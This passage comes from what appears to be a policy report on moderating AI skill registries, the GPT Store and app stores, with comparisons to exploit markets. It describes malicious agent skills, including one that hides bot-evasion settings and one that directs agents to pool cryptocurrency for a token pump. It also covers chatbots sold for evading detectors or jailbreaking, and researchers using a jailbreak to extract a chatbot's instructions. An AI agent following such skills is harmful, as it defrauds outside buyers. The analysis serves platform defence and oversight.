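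Downloads were concentrated, which would make human review more practical. The top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, and the top 1% received 21%. The top 1% is about 650 skills, which a small team could read. If an attacker faked enough downloads to get a skill into that group, a human would then review it, although a new skill could still do damage before getting there.

All three scanners in the study gave a result for 61,990 skills. Their results differed for 23,702 of these, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The scanner based on a language model labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

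Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found a similar lack of overlap and attribute it to differences in what each scanner examines. ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 of the 67,453 skills in their data. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of those and SkillSpector only 7%. Among the 25,504 skills that ClawHub called suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75%. These percentages don't measure the scanners' accuracy, because the model that gave the final verdict had seen their results.

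For a more independent test, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanner results. The model-based scanner had flagged 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25%, and the pattern checks 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

Those rates are good evidence against treating a clean scan as proof of safety. They don't mean that a quarter of apparently clean skills are malware, because the reviewers were looking for privacy and financial risks as well as malice, and the pool contained only 276 skills that had not changed since March.

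Outside researchers have also lost some of their access. During the study, the registry's public archive of skill files went offline and the text of users' comments disappeared from the site. OpenClaw has since released a cleaned copy of the skills and scan results from 31 May, which partly makes up for the loss.

### The arithmetic of screening

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 60,000 skills, 2% of which are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The first column of figures below shows the result. The second shows what happens if only 0.3% of skills are malicious, and the third returns to 2% but with a better scanner.

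| | Illustration | Fewer malicious skills | Better scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 1,200 | 180 | 1,200 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,080 | 162 | 1,134 |
| Missed | 120 | 18 | 66 |
| Clean skills wrongly flagged | 2,940 | 2,991 | 882 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 5% | 56% |

*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a scanner that, in a test on 390 labelled skills, caught 94.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. About 91% of its flags were correct, but 14% of the skills in that test were malicious. If only 2% were malicious, the same detection and false-positive rates would make only 56% of flags correct. Other scanners did much worse on the test, including one that caught every malicious skill but also flagged 92% of the clean ones.

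The true share of malicious skills is probably closer to 0.3% than 2%. ClawHub's 206 malicious verdicts cover 0.3% of its skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that used behaviour to confirm that 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%) were malicious. Both figures leave out any malicious skills that the checks missed. In *MalSkills* (2026), a scan of about 150,000 skills flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 of them (65%), so a well-designed scanner can do far better than the illustration suggests.

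Much higher figures usually count warnings or weaknesses. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found a critical issue in 13.4% of 3,984 skills, where an issue is a dangerous pattern detected by a scan, not necessarily a confirmed attack.

If a registry automatically blocked everything in the first column, it would block 2,940 harmless skills. Checking all 4,020 flags by hand, at an assumed 20 minutes each, would take 1,340 hours, or more than 33 working weeks for one person. The registry could save most of that time by reviewing only the cases that authors appeal, but some honest authors would give up rather than appeal. Appeals would also not reveal the 120 malicious skills that the scan missed, since their authors have no reason to complain. To find those, the registry needs user reports, repeat scans and spot checks of skills with clean results.

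Warnings are less disruptive than blocking, but ClawHub labelled 38% of its skills suspicious in the May data, and users who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them. The registry could reserve automatic blocking for strong evidence, such as a match with known malware, and have a person review less certain cases before banning anyone.

Reviewers can also save time by looking at the project a skill belongs to. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Matters* that ClawHub's scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills. They took 2,887 flagged pairs of skills and code repositories from across the ecosystem and compared each skill with its surrounding project. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A request for a cloud password, for example, is alarming in a recipe finder but normal in a project for managing cloud servers.

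Attackers can exploit a project's good reputation too. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that someone could have taken over, affecting 121 skills.

Human judgement is the expensive part of screening, and computing costs are not the main obstacle to improving it. Hou and Yang's system costs an average of 0.6 cents per skill, so PromptBase's 83-cent commission on one average sale would pay for more than 130 scans. The system uses human review only when three AI models still disagree after receiving one another's evidence. Only four of the 83 most suspicious skills went to human review, including a malicious one that a simple majority vote would have let through.

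### Skills meant to harm other people

Many of these checks look for a mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does. A skill meant for use against other people may do exactly what it claims. For example, a skill might collect public information about a named person and write a summary. A recruiter could use it before an interview, and a stalker could use it to find a former partner. The skill's text would be identical in both cases, and neither user would have a reason to report it.

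Some harmful skills can be identified from their own text. The only malicious skill among Hou and Yang's split decisions was grok-scraper, whose harmless description concealed settings that help automated browsing avoid detection. Their system flagged the mismatch between the description and the instructions. If the author had openly described those settings, there would have been no such mismatch.

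One of the five skills Unit 42 described, letssendit, could have harmed people who never installed it. It told agents to pool their cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the skill's operator would buy first at the lowest price. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine demand, then lose money when the operator sold. The skill had passed existing detection tools. Its instructions to pool money were visible, but a reviewer had to work out who would profit from the scheme and who would lose money.

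Research on malicious skills mostly leaves out cases where people use skills to harm others. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), for instance, assumes that the attacker publishes a skill and that "unsuspecting users" install it. The low rates of confirmed malicious skills are therefore weak evidence of how often people use skills against others.

ClawHub can reject a skill that openly advertises fraud or stalking. When a skill has both good and bad uses, the evidence of misuse is in the requests people make with it, which a model provider may see but ClawHub normally doesn't. ClawHub could send providers the text of skills it has removed for misuse so they can look for the same instructions in their own traffic.

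## Review before listing in OpenAI's GPT Store and the phone app stores

OpenAI can see what people ask the custom chatbots in its GPT Store to do, and it knows which account built each one. ClawHub's operators normally can't see what people ask a skill to do after installing it. If pre-listing review works well anywhere, it should work in the GPT Store.

Apple and Google see less of what happens inside an app than OpenAI sees inside a GPT, but they have reviewed apps for much longer and take a share of what the apps earn. In 2026, both had trouble keeping out apps that edit photographs to make people appear nude.

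### What outsiders found in the GPT Store

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024, when people had already built over three million GPTs. It relied on automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to find GPTs that broke its rules. Within two days, Quartz reported a flood of AI girlfriend chatbots, and by March TechCrunch reported that the store was filling up with spam. Other journalists found chatbots that imitated public figures, infringed copyright or promised to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The examples in these articles don't show how common such chatbots were.

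In *GPTRACKER* (2025), Shen, Shen and two colleagues, who had all worked on the 2023 study of jailbreak sharing, tried to count the store's chatbots. The front page showed only about 200, so every two weeks they searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words. After 16 rounds between March and October 2024, they had details of 755,297 chatbots.

They then gave each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions to GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with a list of 11 things OpenAI prohibited. The model scored the chatbot's risk on each item from 0 to 1. The researchers ran every query three times and averaged the scores.

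Two of the researchers labelled 459 chatbots by hand to choose a cut-off score. At 0.70, 74% of the chatbots the model flagged did break the rules, and the model caught 83% of the rule-breaking chatbots in the sample. In the full collection, 3,166 chatbots passed that score. Two researchers read all those listings and kept only the ones both judged to be misuse, which left 2,051 chatbots from 1,634 builders.

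| Category | Chatbots | Common subjects, judging by words in the listings |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | Hacking, getting around bans in games |
| Fraud | 544 | Disguising AI-written text |
| Economic harm | 338 | Sports betting |
| Pornography | 174 | Sexual chat, adult content |
| Physical harm | 156 | Weapons, war |
| Malware | 148 | Malicious code, hacking |
| Hate speech | 123 | Insults |
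| Privacy violation | 50 | Collecting personal details |
| Political lobbying | 26 | Campaign material |
| Government decisions | 8 | Immigration, court work |

The category counts add up to 2,277 because some chatbots broke more than one rule. The researchers found no chatbots that offered child abuse material, the eleventh category.

"Misused" here means the listing broke OpenAI's rules, whether or not anyone was harmed. A chatbot that recommends football bets counts the same as one that offers to write malware.

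Shen and colleagues also tested the 1,314 misused chatbots that came with suggested opening questions. They recorded 4,579 conversations, made up of 28,464 "flows", which are single messages passed between the user, the model and any tools it calls. The chatbots answered most of the questions their builders had suggested.

Few of the misused chatbots were widely used. They averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total, and about 300,000 of those were with a single chatbot that rewrote AI-generated text to get past detectors. More than two-thirds of the misused chatbots had no reviews.

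### Why 2,051 out of 755,297 is not the rate of misuse

Dividing one number by the other gives 0.27%, or about one chatbot in 370. The true rate of rule-breaking is probably higher.

The researchers could judge a chatbot only by its public listing, so they missed those that hid their purpose, except for some they found by checking the web addresses that builders displayed on their pages. Security services had labelled 50 of these addresses, or the sites they redirected to, as phishing, malware or spam. The links appeared on 446 chatbots, most of which posed as ordinary services.

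The count also leaves out chatbots that only one of the two reviewers considered misuse, and those that the model scored too low. To check for the latter, Shen and colleagues read 120 randomly chosen chatbots that the model had passed, and found no misuse. That is reassuring, but 120 is a small sample from about 752,000. If a share *p* of those chatbots broke the rules, the chance of drawing 120 clean ones in a row would be

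(1 − p)¹²⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no missed chatbots to about 18,500, nine times the number the study confirmed. The researchers found four more by searching the passed listings for the word "jailbreak". In an earlier study by Su and colleagues, people read 1,000 GPTs and found eight (0.8%) that broke the rules.

The denominator is also flawed because it includes chatbots that had disappeared by the end of the study and omits those that a search for common English words would not find. No one outside OpenAI knows how many chatbots the company rejected before they reached the store, so the 0.27% can't measure how well its review worked.

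The figure of 2,051 is best treated as a minimum count of chatbots whose rule-breaking anyone could have spotted by reading the listing. The number of seriously harmful chatbots might be lower, since many of those counted give betting tips or disguise essays.

### What OpenAI removed and what it could have seen

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 chatbots to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. When they next collected data, two weeks later, 1,316 (73%) were gone. This was the largest removal of misused chatbots in their data, and more disappeared over the following weeks. The researchers sent OpenAI a second list of 247 in November.

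OpenAI evidently had little difficulty deciding what to remove once it had a list, but it had no list until then, even though many of these chatbots had been in the store for months. The researchers' method needed about 2.3 million short queries to a cheap OpenAI model and two people to read the 3,166 results. OpenAI could have done the same with better information, because it could read the chatbots' stored instructions and outsiders could not. When the researchers got one chatbot to reveal its instructions, they included a well-known jailbreak, which OpenAI could have searched for in every chatbot in the store.

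OpenAI could also have checked its own rankings. The chatbot with 300,000 conversations ranked 18th worldwide in the Writing category, so anyone reviewing the top 20 in each category would have found it in an afternoon.

Some builders seem to have tried to fill the store's search results. The day after the store opened, one account published 97 chatbots in four hours, all for evading AI detectors. Another published 80 on subjects from coding to logo design, each displaying a link to a suspected malware site. Users had 139,435 interactions with the chatbots linked to that site. The study does not measure whether publishing so many chatbots improved either account's ranking, but a daily publishing limit for new accounts would have stopped both.

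Only five builders put up a replacement after OpenAI removed a misused chatbot. For one of them, OpenAI had removed a chatbot with "JAILBROKEN" in its name around the end of July. On 3 August, the builder created a replacement with the same name minus that word. OpenAI could have caught the replacement by comparing the account's new chatbots with those it had just removed.

The plugins that are replacing GPTs can also connect to outside apps. Those connections deserve particular attention because a safeguard on what OpenAI's model writes does little about material from other sources. Only 90 of the misused chatbots used an outside service, but one of them displayed pornography directly from another company's website.

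### How Apple and Google admit and remove apps

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* state that experts review every app and that Apple scans each one for malware. Developers must give reviewers a working login, keep the app's servers running during the review, and describe new features specifically. The rules forbid hidden features and require accurate contact details and honest answers to the questions that determine an app's age rating.

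Google Play's rules are more explicit about undressing and ban any app that offers to show people without their clothes, even if it is presented as a joke. Both companies take up to 30% of in-app purchases such as subscriptions.

A developer who tries to trick Apple's reviewers can lose the app and the account. Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts last year, according to Rijo's *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (2026). Since 2021, developers have been able to appeal if they think Apple treated them unfairly, as MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines, Says Developers Can Now Appeal* (2021) reported.

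Most iPhone apps can be installed only through Apple's store, so Apple also has control over distribution that no prompt platform has. In the European Union and Japan, people can get apps from other marketplaces, but Apple still checks those apps and can block them from installing.

### Apps that undress people in photographs

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, published three studies of nudify apps in 2026. For the first, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, its staff searched for words such as "undress" and tested dozens of the apps that came up. They used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist.

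In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* looked at how people find the apps. Staff searched for seven terms and tested the first ten results for each. The group's October study, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), repeated the exercise with 14 terms and accounts registered as a 13-year-old boy's.

| | January | April | October |
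|---|---|---|---|
| Apps found | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 20 on Google, 18 on Apple | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Revenue per download | 17 cents | 25 cents | 71 cents |

In January, 38 apps were in both stores, so the 102 listings represented 64 different apps.

The revenue figures are an analytics firm's estimates of everything the apps earned, and many of the apps do other things, such as making cartoons or animating family photos. The October searches included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which would have brought up some very popular general-purpose apps, so the jump to $3.9 billion does not mean that the trade in fake nudes grew thirtyfold in six months. None of the three studies shows how much people paid specifically to undress someone.

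The Tech Transparency Project's definition of a "nudify app" is also broad. Its January report included apps that put a woman in a bikini as well as those that showed her naked, and it counted some apps because of the templates they advertised, without testing them. The lawyer for one such app, Reface, said Google had investigated it after the report and found that it complied with every policy. Readers who take "nudify app" literally will overestimate how many of these apps produced nudes, although putting a stranger in a bikini without asking her can still be abusive.

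The evidence on search is harder to dispute. It shows that Apple and Google not only missed apps that could undress women or show them scantily clad, but also recommended them through their own systems. In April, such apps made up about 40% of the top results in each store. Apple's search box completed "AI NS" to a phrase that led to several more, and Apple had sold the top position in three of the seven searches to such apps. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template for removing the clothes of "a real person".

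The stores acted quickly after each inquiry. In January, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. In April, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. Some developers fixed their apps instead. By April, three that had produced nudes in January (DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart) no longer did so in tests, though they would still show a woman in a bikini.

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Chiu relied on California law and noted that the companies had been on notice for almost a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was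 closing their developers' accounts.

By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". But the test accounts could still find 135 apps through other terms, with or without parental controls. Those controls depend on age ratings, which both stores base on what developers say about their own apps.

### Why Grok stayed in the stores

In January 2026, X users were asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed minors. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove both X and the separate Grok app. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of people this way. Both apps were still available when the Tech Transparency Project published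 its January report, and Grok was the top unpaid result for "nudify" in Apple's store.

There was a reasonable case for leaving the X and Grok apps up. Most people use them for other things, and removing X would have cut off a major source of news and argument over one feature that its owner could switch off. Under Apple's guidelines, services "used primarily" for pornography or the objectification of real people may be removed without notice, but X is not used primarily for either.

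But Apple's rules also require an app to filter objectionable material before it appears, and X had clearly not done this. A small developer could expect to have an app removed for the same failure. Leaving Grok available made the rule look negotiable for large companies. Apple and Google could have set a public deadline for X to disable the feature, treating it much like the developers Apple warned that same month.

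The feature did change, but the demands on the app stores may have had little to do with it, since regulators in several countries had opened investigations by then. The Grok app refused to undress anyone when the Tech Transparency Project tested it for its April study.

Another app, Uncensored AI, came up in a search for "undress" and used Grok to edit a picture of a clothed woman to make her topless. It warned users that xAI might process their pictures. Its developer in Tokyo said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce this, and tightened the settings. Apple could remove that app, but xAI, which supplied the model, could stop such requests from every app that used Grok.

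### Apps that change after approval

On 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment on its third study, Apple strengthened its guidelines. One new rule restates the ban on apps that show reviewers one thing and users another. Apple also said that apps must now "proactively prevent and remove" nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones. Rijo found the guideline itself milder than this announcement. The guideline names such images among the "particular challenges" of user content, then lists essentially the same four safeguards as before.

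Two weeks later, a WIRED investigation showed why better wording was not enough. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the investigation, which covered a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites. The makers presented the apps as language tutors, workout coaches and the like. Once installed, an app contacted its maker's server, which determined whether the user saw the harmless version or a tool for making explicit images from photographs. Users who came through the network's advertisements on Meta's platforms seemed more likely to get the explicit version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week.

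Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026). That figure can't be compared with the 400, because the 400 include websites and apps from Google's store.

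Tsai, who develops Mac software, argues that Apple's reviewers cannot prevent this kind of deception and can only punish it afterwards. This is true of a single check before listing, because the developer controls what the server sends to the reviewer. But Apple's staff could keep checking after listing by installing apps on ordinary phones through the advertisements that customers click, and by looking for groups of developers who publish dozens of similar apps a week. In April, the Tech Transparency Project found 38 offending listings among the 95 it tested, so a company of Apple's size could do the same every month.

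### Whether a commission weakens enforcement

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Apple and Google may have been less vigilant because they profit from these apps. At the full 30% commission, the two companies would have earned about $35 million from the apps in its January study over the apps' lifetimes, plus advertising revenue. Chiu also believes they earned millions in commissions. The group asked both companies what they do with the revenue from apps that violate their policies, and neither answered.

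Most of what is known about other platforms counts against this explanation. FlowGPT and Poe left most of the malicious chatbots up after researchers reported them in 2023, though neither was earning a commission on sales. OpenAI did not sell GPTs individually, yet it missed more than 2,000 that broke its rules in plain language. In all these cases, as with Apple and Google, the platform either did not check carefully enough or did not act on reports. Besides, $35 million is trivial for two companies with annual sales in the hundreds of billions. Apple also rejects all pornography, which must cost it far more in lost commissions.

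A commission is more likely to affect decisions about popular apps with one bad feature. If a photo editor earns $50 million a year, a store taking 30% would lose $15 million a year by removing it and nothing by asking its developer to fix the feature. Asking for a fix is often better for users too, since millions of them use the editor for holiday pictures. The store's motive is therefore hard to detect, because concern for users and concern for revenue might lead to the same decision.

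The Tech Transparency Project has given Apple and Google lists of offending apps, and analytics firms estimate what each app earns. If the stores took longer to act against high earners than against low earners with the same feature, that would be evidence of a conflict of interest. The comparison would need to separate apps built to digitally undress people from general editing apps, because general editing apps earn more and have a stronger case for staying in the stores.

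The stores could also remove most of their financial incentive to tolerate such apps by giving up their commission on any they take down for this reason, preferably by refunding customers who did not know what they were buying. At present, Apple could keep its commission on a year's subscriptions even if it removed the app the day after a newspaper asked about it.

Commissions also have a benefit, because they can pay for review. WonderSnap, one of the smaller apps in the January study, had earned $50,000, of which the stores would take up to $15,000. That would pay for many hours of testing, whereas PromptBase gets 83 cents from an average sale.

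### The cost of rejecting the wrong app

Stricter review also hurts honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review at Apple, says he kept the rules vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not look for loopholes. In passages that Tsai quotes, he argues that this works only if reviewers tell developers what they did wrong, because vague rules otherwise become a trap.

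He describes the developer of an AI photo app who received a termination notice alleging a pattern of manipulative or misleading behaviour. The notice named no app, version or date, and included no screenshot. In Shoemaker's time, he says, a separate fraud team handled such terminations, and only for real fraud, such as manipulated reviews. Since about the middle of 2026, he has seen App Review issue them itself. Reviewers who are tired of a developer's tenth resubmission may therefore now also decide whether that developer is dishonest.

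This is one former manager's account, and Apple may have evidence that it left out of the notice. But a developer whose account is closed can lose every app they own. If even 1% of the 193,000 accounts Apple closed last year were closed by mistake, it would have wronged 1,930 developers. Many of those accounts probably belonged to obvious fraudsters, so the error rate among developers with a real business could be higher than the overall rate.

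In the GPT Store study, the two reviewers did not agree that 1,115 (35%) of the 3,166 chatbots the model flagged were misuse. Shen and colleagues examined 120 false alarms. Of these, 63 showed no apparent misuse, 22 were games or fiction, and 26 were built to prevent misuse, for instance by detecting scams. A store that removed every chatbot the model flagged would therefore have removed some that protected people.

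Apple could reduce these problems without weakening its rules. It could name the offending feature, attach a screenshot, and have someone outside App Review approve any account closure. It should immediately hide apps that make fake nudes of people, and decide later whether to close the developer's account. If the developer turns out to be innocent, they lose a few days' sales, which is less harmful than leaving up an app that makes fake nudes the victim can't get back once her classmates have them.

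### What a prompt platform can copy

Review before listing should work better for a plain prompt than for an app, because a prompt's text can't load new content from a server after approval. If its author edits it, the shop can review it again, as PromptBase says it does. A custom chatbot or agent skill that fetches material from elsewhere lacks this advantage, so a platform should check those connections repeatedly or restrict them to services it has approved.

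Prompt sites can also easily adopt ranking penalties. A site can keep new items out of its search results until someone has checked them, and it can review the top items on its popularity lists. It should judge the items and not just the search terms, since people found undressing apps by searching for photo editors. If the site makes a mistake, a ranking penalty also harms an honest author less than removal would.

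Identity checks would work better against some sellers than others. In the GPT Store, 1,509 of the 1,634 builders of misused chatbots had made only one, and the other 125 had made 542 between them. If OpenAI had verified every builder's identity and banned each one after a first offence, it would have prevented at most 417 of the 2,051 chatbots, or about a fifth. The hidden network in the app stores published dozens of apps in some weeks, so stopping its owners from opening new accounts could have prevented far more.

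A verified identity is also no sign of good intentions. Builders had to prove that they owned a website before they could show it on their profile, and 50 of them showed malicious sites. Builders of misused chatbots were slightly more likely than others to link a LinkedIn account (7.8% against 5.4%). Platforms should use identity checks to make bans last and to trace payments, but not display them as a mark of quality. A free site would lose some harmless contributors if it demanded identity documents, so it makes more sense to require them only from people who earn money or publish in bulk.

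Prompt sites lack the control that app stores have over installation. Apple can stop most iPhone users from installing an app it has removed, but a prompt site can't stop anyone from pasting text into ChatGPT. Even Apple's control has limits, since undressing apps that Apple and Google had removed kept working on the Tech Transparency Project's test phones. But the owner of such a phone can't easily pass the app on to a thousand strangers, while the buyer of a prompt can share it with that many in one post.

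The nearest equivalent to Apple's power is the model provider's ability to refuse a request. Deleting a GPT makes it unavailable to everyone at once, but its instructions may already have leaked, as they did to Shen and colleagues, so OpenAI still needs to look for the same text in ordinary conversations.

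## What markets for software exploits teach

Software companies have dealt for decades with outsiders who find and sell ways to break their products. This trade resembles the jailbreak trade more closely than an app store does, because the seller offers a way around another company's protections. It is also older and better documented than the jailbreak trade.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. For example, a flaw in a phone's lock screen might let a thief in without the passcode, and the exploit would be the program the thief uses to get past the screen. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it, since the maker has had no days to fix it.

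### Who buys exploits and what they pay

Someone who finds a flaw in software can report it to the maker, which may pay a bug bounty. Apple (2025) doubled its top reward to $2 million, for an attack that takes over a device without the owner doing anything, and bonuses can bring the total to more than $5 million. By then Apple had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. It also pays $1,000 for reports of little practical importance, mainly to encourage newcomers.

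Governments buy exploits to spy on people or unlock suspects' phones, and spyware companies buy them to build products for governments. Many of these deals go through a broker. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) puts the usual commission at 15% to 17%, slightly less than PromptBase's 20%. This compilation is unsigned and misdates one criminal sentence, so its figures need some caution. But it separates completed sales from brokers' advertised prices, and most of the sales below come from it.

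| Year | Item | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2007 | Linux exploit | A US government agency | $50,000 |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | A US government contractor | $250,000 |
| 2013 | Adobe Flash exploit, not exclusive | Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company | $45,000 |
| 2014 | Windows exploit, exclusive | Hacking Team | $95,000 |
| 2016 | Means of unlocking one model of iPhone | The FBI | $900,000 |
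| 2022 to 2025 | Eight stolen exploits | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | $1.3 million |

A lone seller had little idea what to charge. Charlie Miller, the American researcher who sold the Linux exploit, turned down $10,000 from one agency. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and Miller eventually took $50,000 without that condition.

The buyer of an exploit also has trouble checking it before paying, because the seller can't show how it works without giving it away. PromptBase hides the text of its prompts for the same reason. Hacking Team paid for some of its Flash exploits in monthly instalments, which presumably gave it some protection if an exploit stopped working early.

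Advertised prices can be far higher than anything in the table. Operation Zero has publicly offered up to $20 million for a complete attack on a phone, but it paid an average of $162,500 each for the eight stolen exploits, which prosecutors described as components. This difference makes the comparison unfair, though it is used in the compilation as evidence that brokers pay much less than they advertise.

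Criminals buy exploits too, and may get them secondhand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians. At the end of the year, Google found it on fake Chinese finance websites, where criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but suspects an active market in used exploits.

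### How long flaws stay secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is the main study of how long zero-days last. It analysed more than 200 of them for RAND, an American research institute, using data from a group that finds such flaws and builds exploits for them. The group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which then had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5.

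Outsiders seldom found the same flaw quickly. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that they had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile of zero-day flaws after a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives a figure below 1% for the first 90 days.

These figures come from one group's collection, which may be unusual. Lawfare points out that the study counted flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rival spies who find a flaw and keep it secret. Brown, an exploit seller whose company Exodus supplies law enforcement, told Motherboard that in his experience the average shelf life was closer to one year and the maximum was three.

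AI has probably shortened these times since. d'Antoine (2026) argues in *Introducing the Half-Day* that any flaw in a popular product is now "halfway" to being public when a researcher finds it, because AI models are searching the same code. She runs Margin Research, a company in the exploit business, and expects the lone hacker with one very valuable exploit to disappear. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* replies that AI has made only the easy flaws common, and that prices for the best exploits have kept rising. Its figures for 2016 and 2019 can't show AI's effect, since they predate these tools. Both views could be right if ordinary flaws now last only weeks while a few very difficult ones become more valuable.

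Jailbreaks were much shorter-lived than software exploits even before AI sped up the search. A long-lasting one in the 2023 study of jailbreak sharing had been online for over 240 days, about a tenth of the average lifespan RAND found for exploits.

### Disclosure deadlines, export controls and sanctions

Most security researchers who want a flaw fixed follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, allow it a fixed time to release a fix (often 90 days), and then publish. The deadline puts pressure on a maker that might otherwise ignore the report. RAND's figures suggest the wait used to be fairly safe, since outsiders found fewer than 1% of flaws during those 90 days. But anyone can use a jailbreak that is already on a public forum while the provider considers the report.

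Governments have tried to control exploit sales through export rules. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. The United States proposed its own version in 2015, but withdrew the draft after researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign company a report about its own product. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

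The controls did affect some companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company needed a separate licence for each sale outside Europe. By then, a leak had shown that its customers included Sudan's intelligence service, which paid €960,000. But export controls cannot bind sellers in countries that don't apply them, and those that do took four years to stop the definition from covering researchers' work. A law against "jailbreak prompts" would probably cover researchers' work too, because a safety researcher's test and a fraudster's tool can be the same text.

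Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments and companies together to address the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states. Google takes part in the process and mentions it at the end of its account of the Coruna kit. Because the code is voluntary, it does little to restrain the spies and thieves who ended up with that kit.

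Sanctions are more forceful. On 24 February 2026, the United States imposed them on the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. According to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*, Operation Zero bought eight exploits from Peter Williams, who ran the hacking-tools division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. The exploits were supposed to be sold only to the US government and its allies. Williams was sentenced to seven years in prison on the day the sanctions were imposed. Prosecutors said his theft cost L3Harris $35 million, about 27 times what Operation Zero paid him.

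The US government also said that Operation Zero never warns the makers of the software and lets its customers use exploits for any purpose, including ransomware. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that the sanctions were the first use of a law against profiting from stolen American trade secrets. That law would not apply to a broker who bought only from the people who had found the flaws. Sanctions make little difference to a Russian seller with a Russian customer, though they should discourage Western researchers from dealing with the company. There are no public figures on whether Operation Zero has bought fewer exploits since it was sanctioned.

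### How GitHub rewrote its rules on exploit code

GitHub hosts plenty of attack software for good reasons. One example is Metasploit, a toolkit of known exploits. Companies hire testers to run it against their networks and find what needs fixing, although criminals can use it too.

In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration exploit for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers were already using the flaws widely. But Gorwa and Veale write that security researchers normally publish such code after a fix is out, and that this is one way they build a reputation. Many researchers were angry about the removal, partly because Microsoft owned GitHub.

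GitHub then published a draft policy and asked for public comments until 1 June (GitHub, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021)). Under the draft, GitHub would remove malware tools that supported "ongoing and active attacks", a rule that could have covered much ordinary research. The final version was narrower. The Hacker News (2021) described the change as a direct result of the criticism in March.

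GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced that the site would explicitly allow research that could also help attackers, and would assume that people who post it mean well. GitHub forbids using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for instance by delivering malware from its servers. If attackers abuse a piece of research very widely, GitHub may restrict access to that copy, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It removes research only as a last resort. It keeps restrictions temporary where possible, tries to contact the owner, and lets the owner appeal.

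The policy also distinguishes GitHub from npm, a registry GitHub owns and from which developers install ready-made code. GitHub considers npm a place for running code, not for research, so a researcher who posts a dangerous package there can't expect the same tolerance as on GitHub.

### Applying GitHub's policy to jailbreaks

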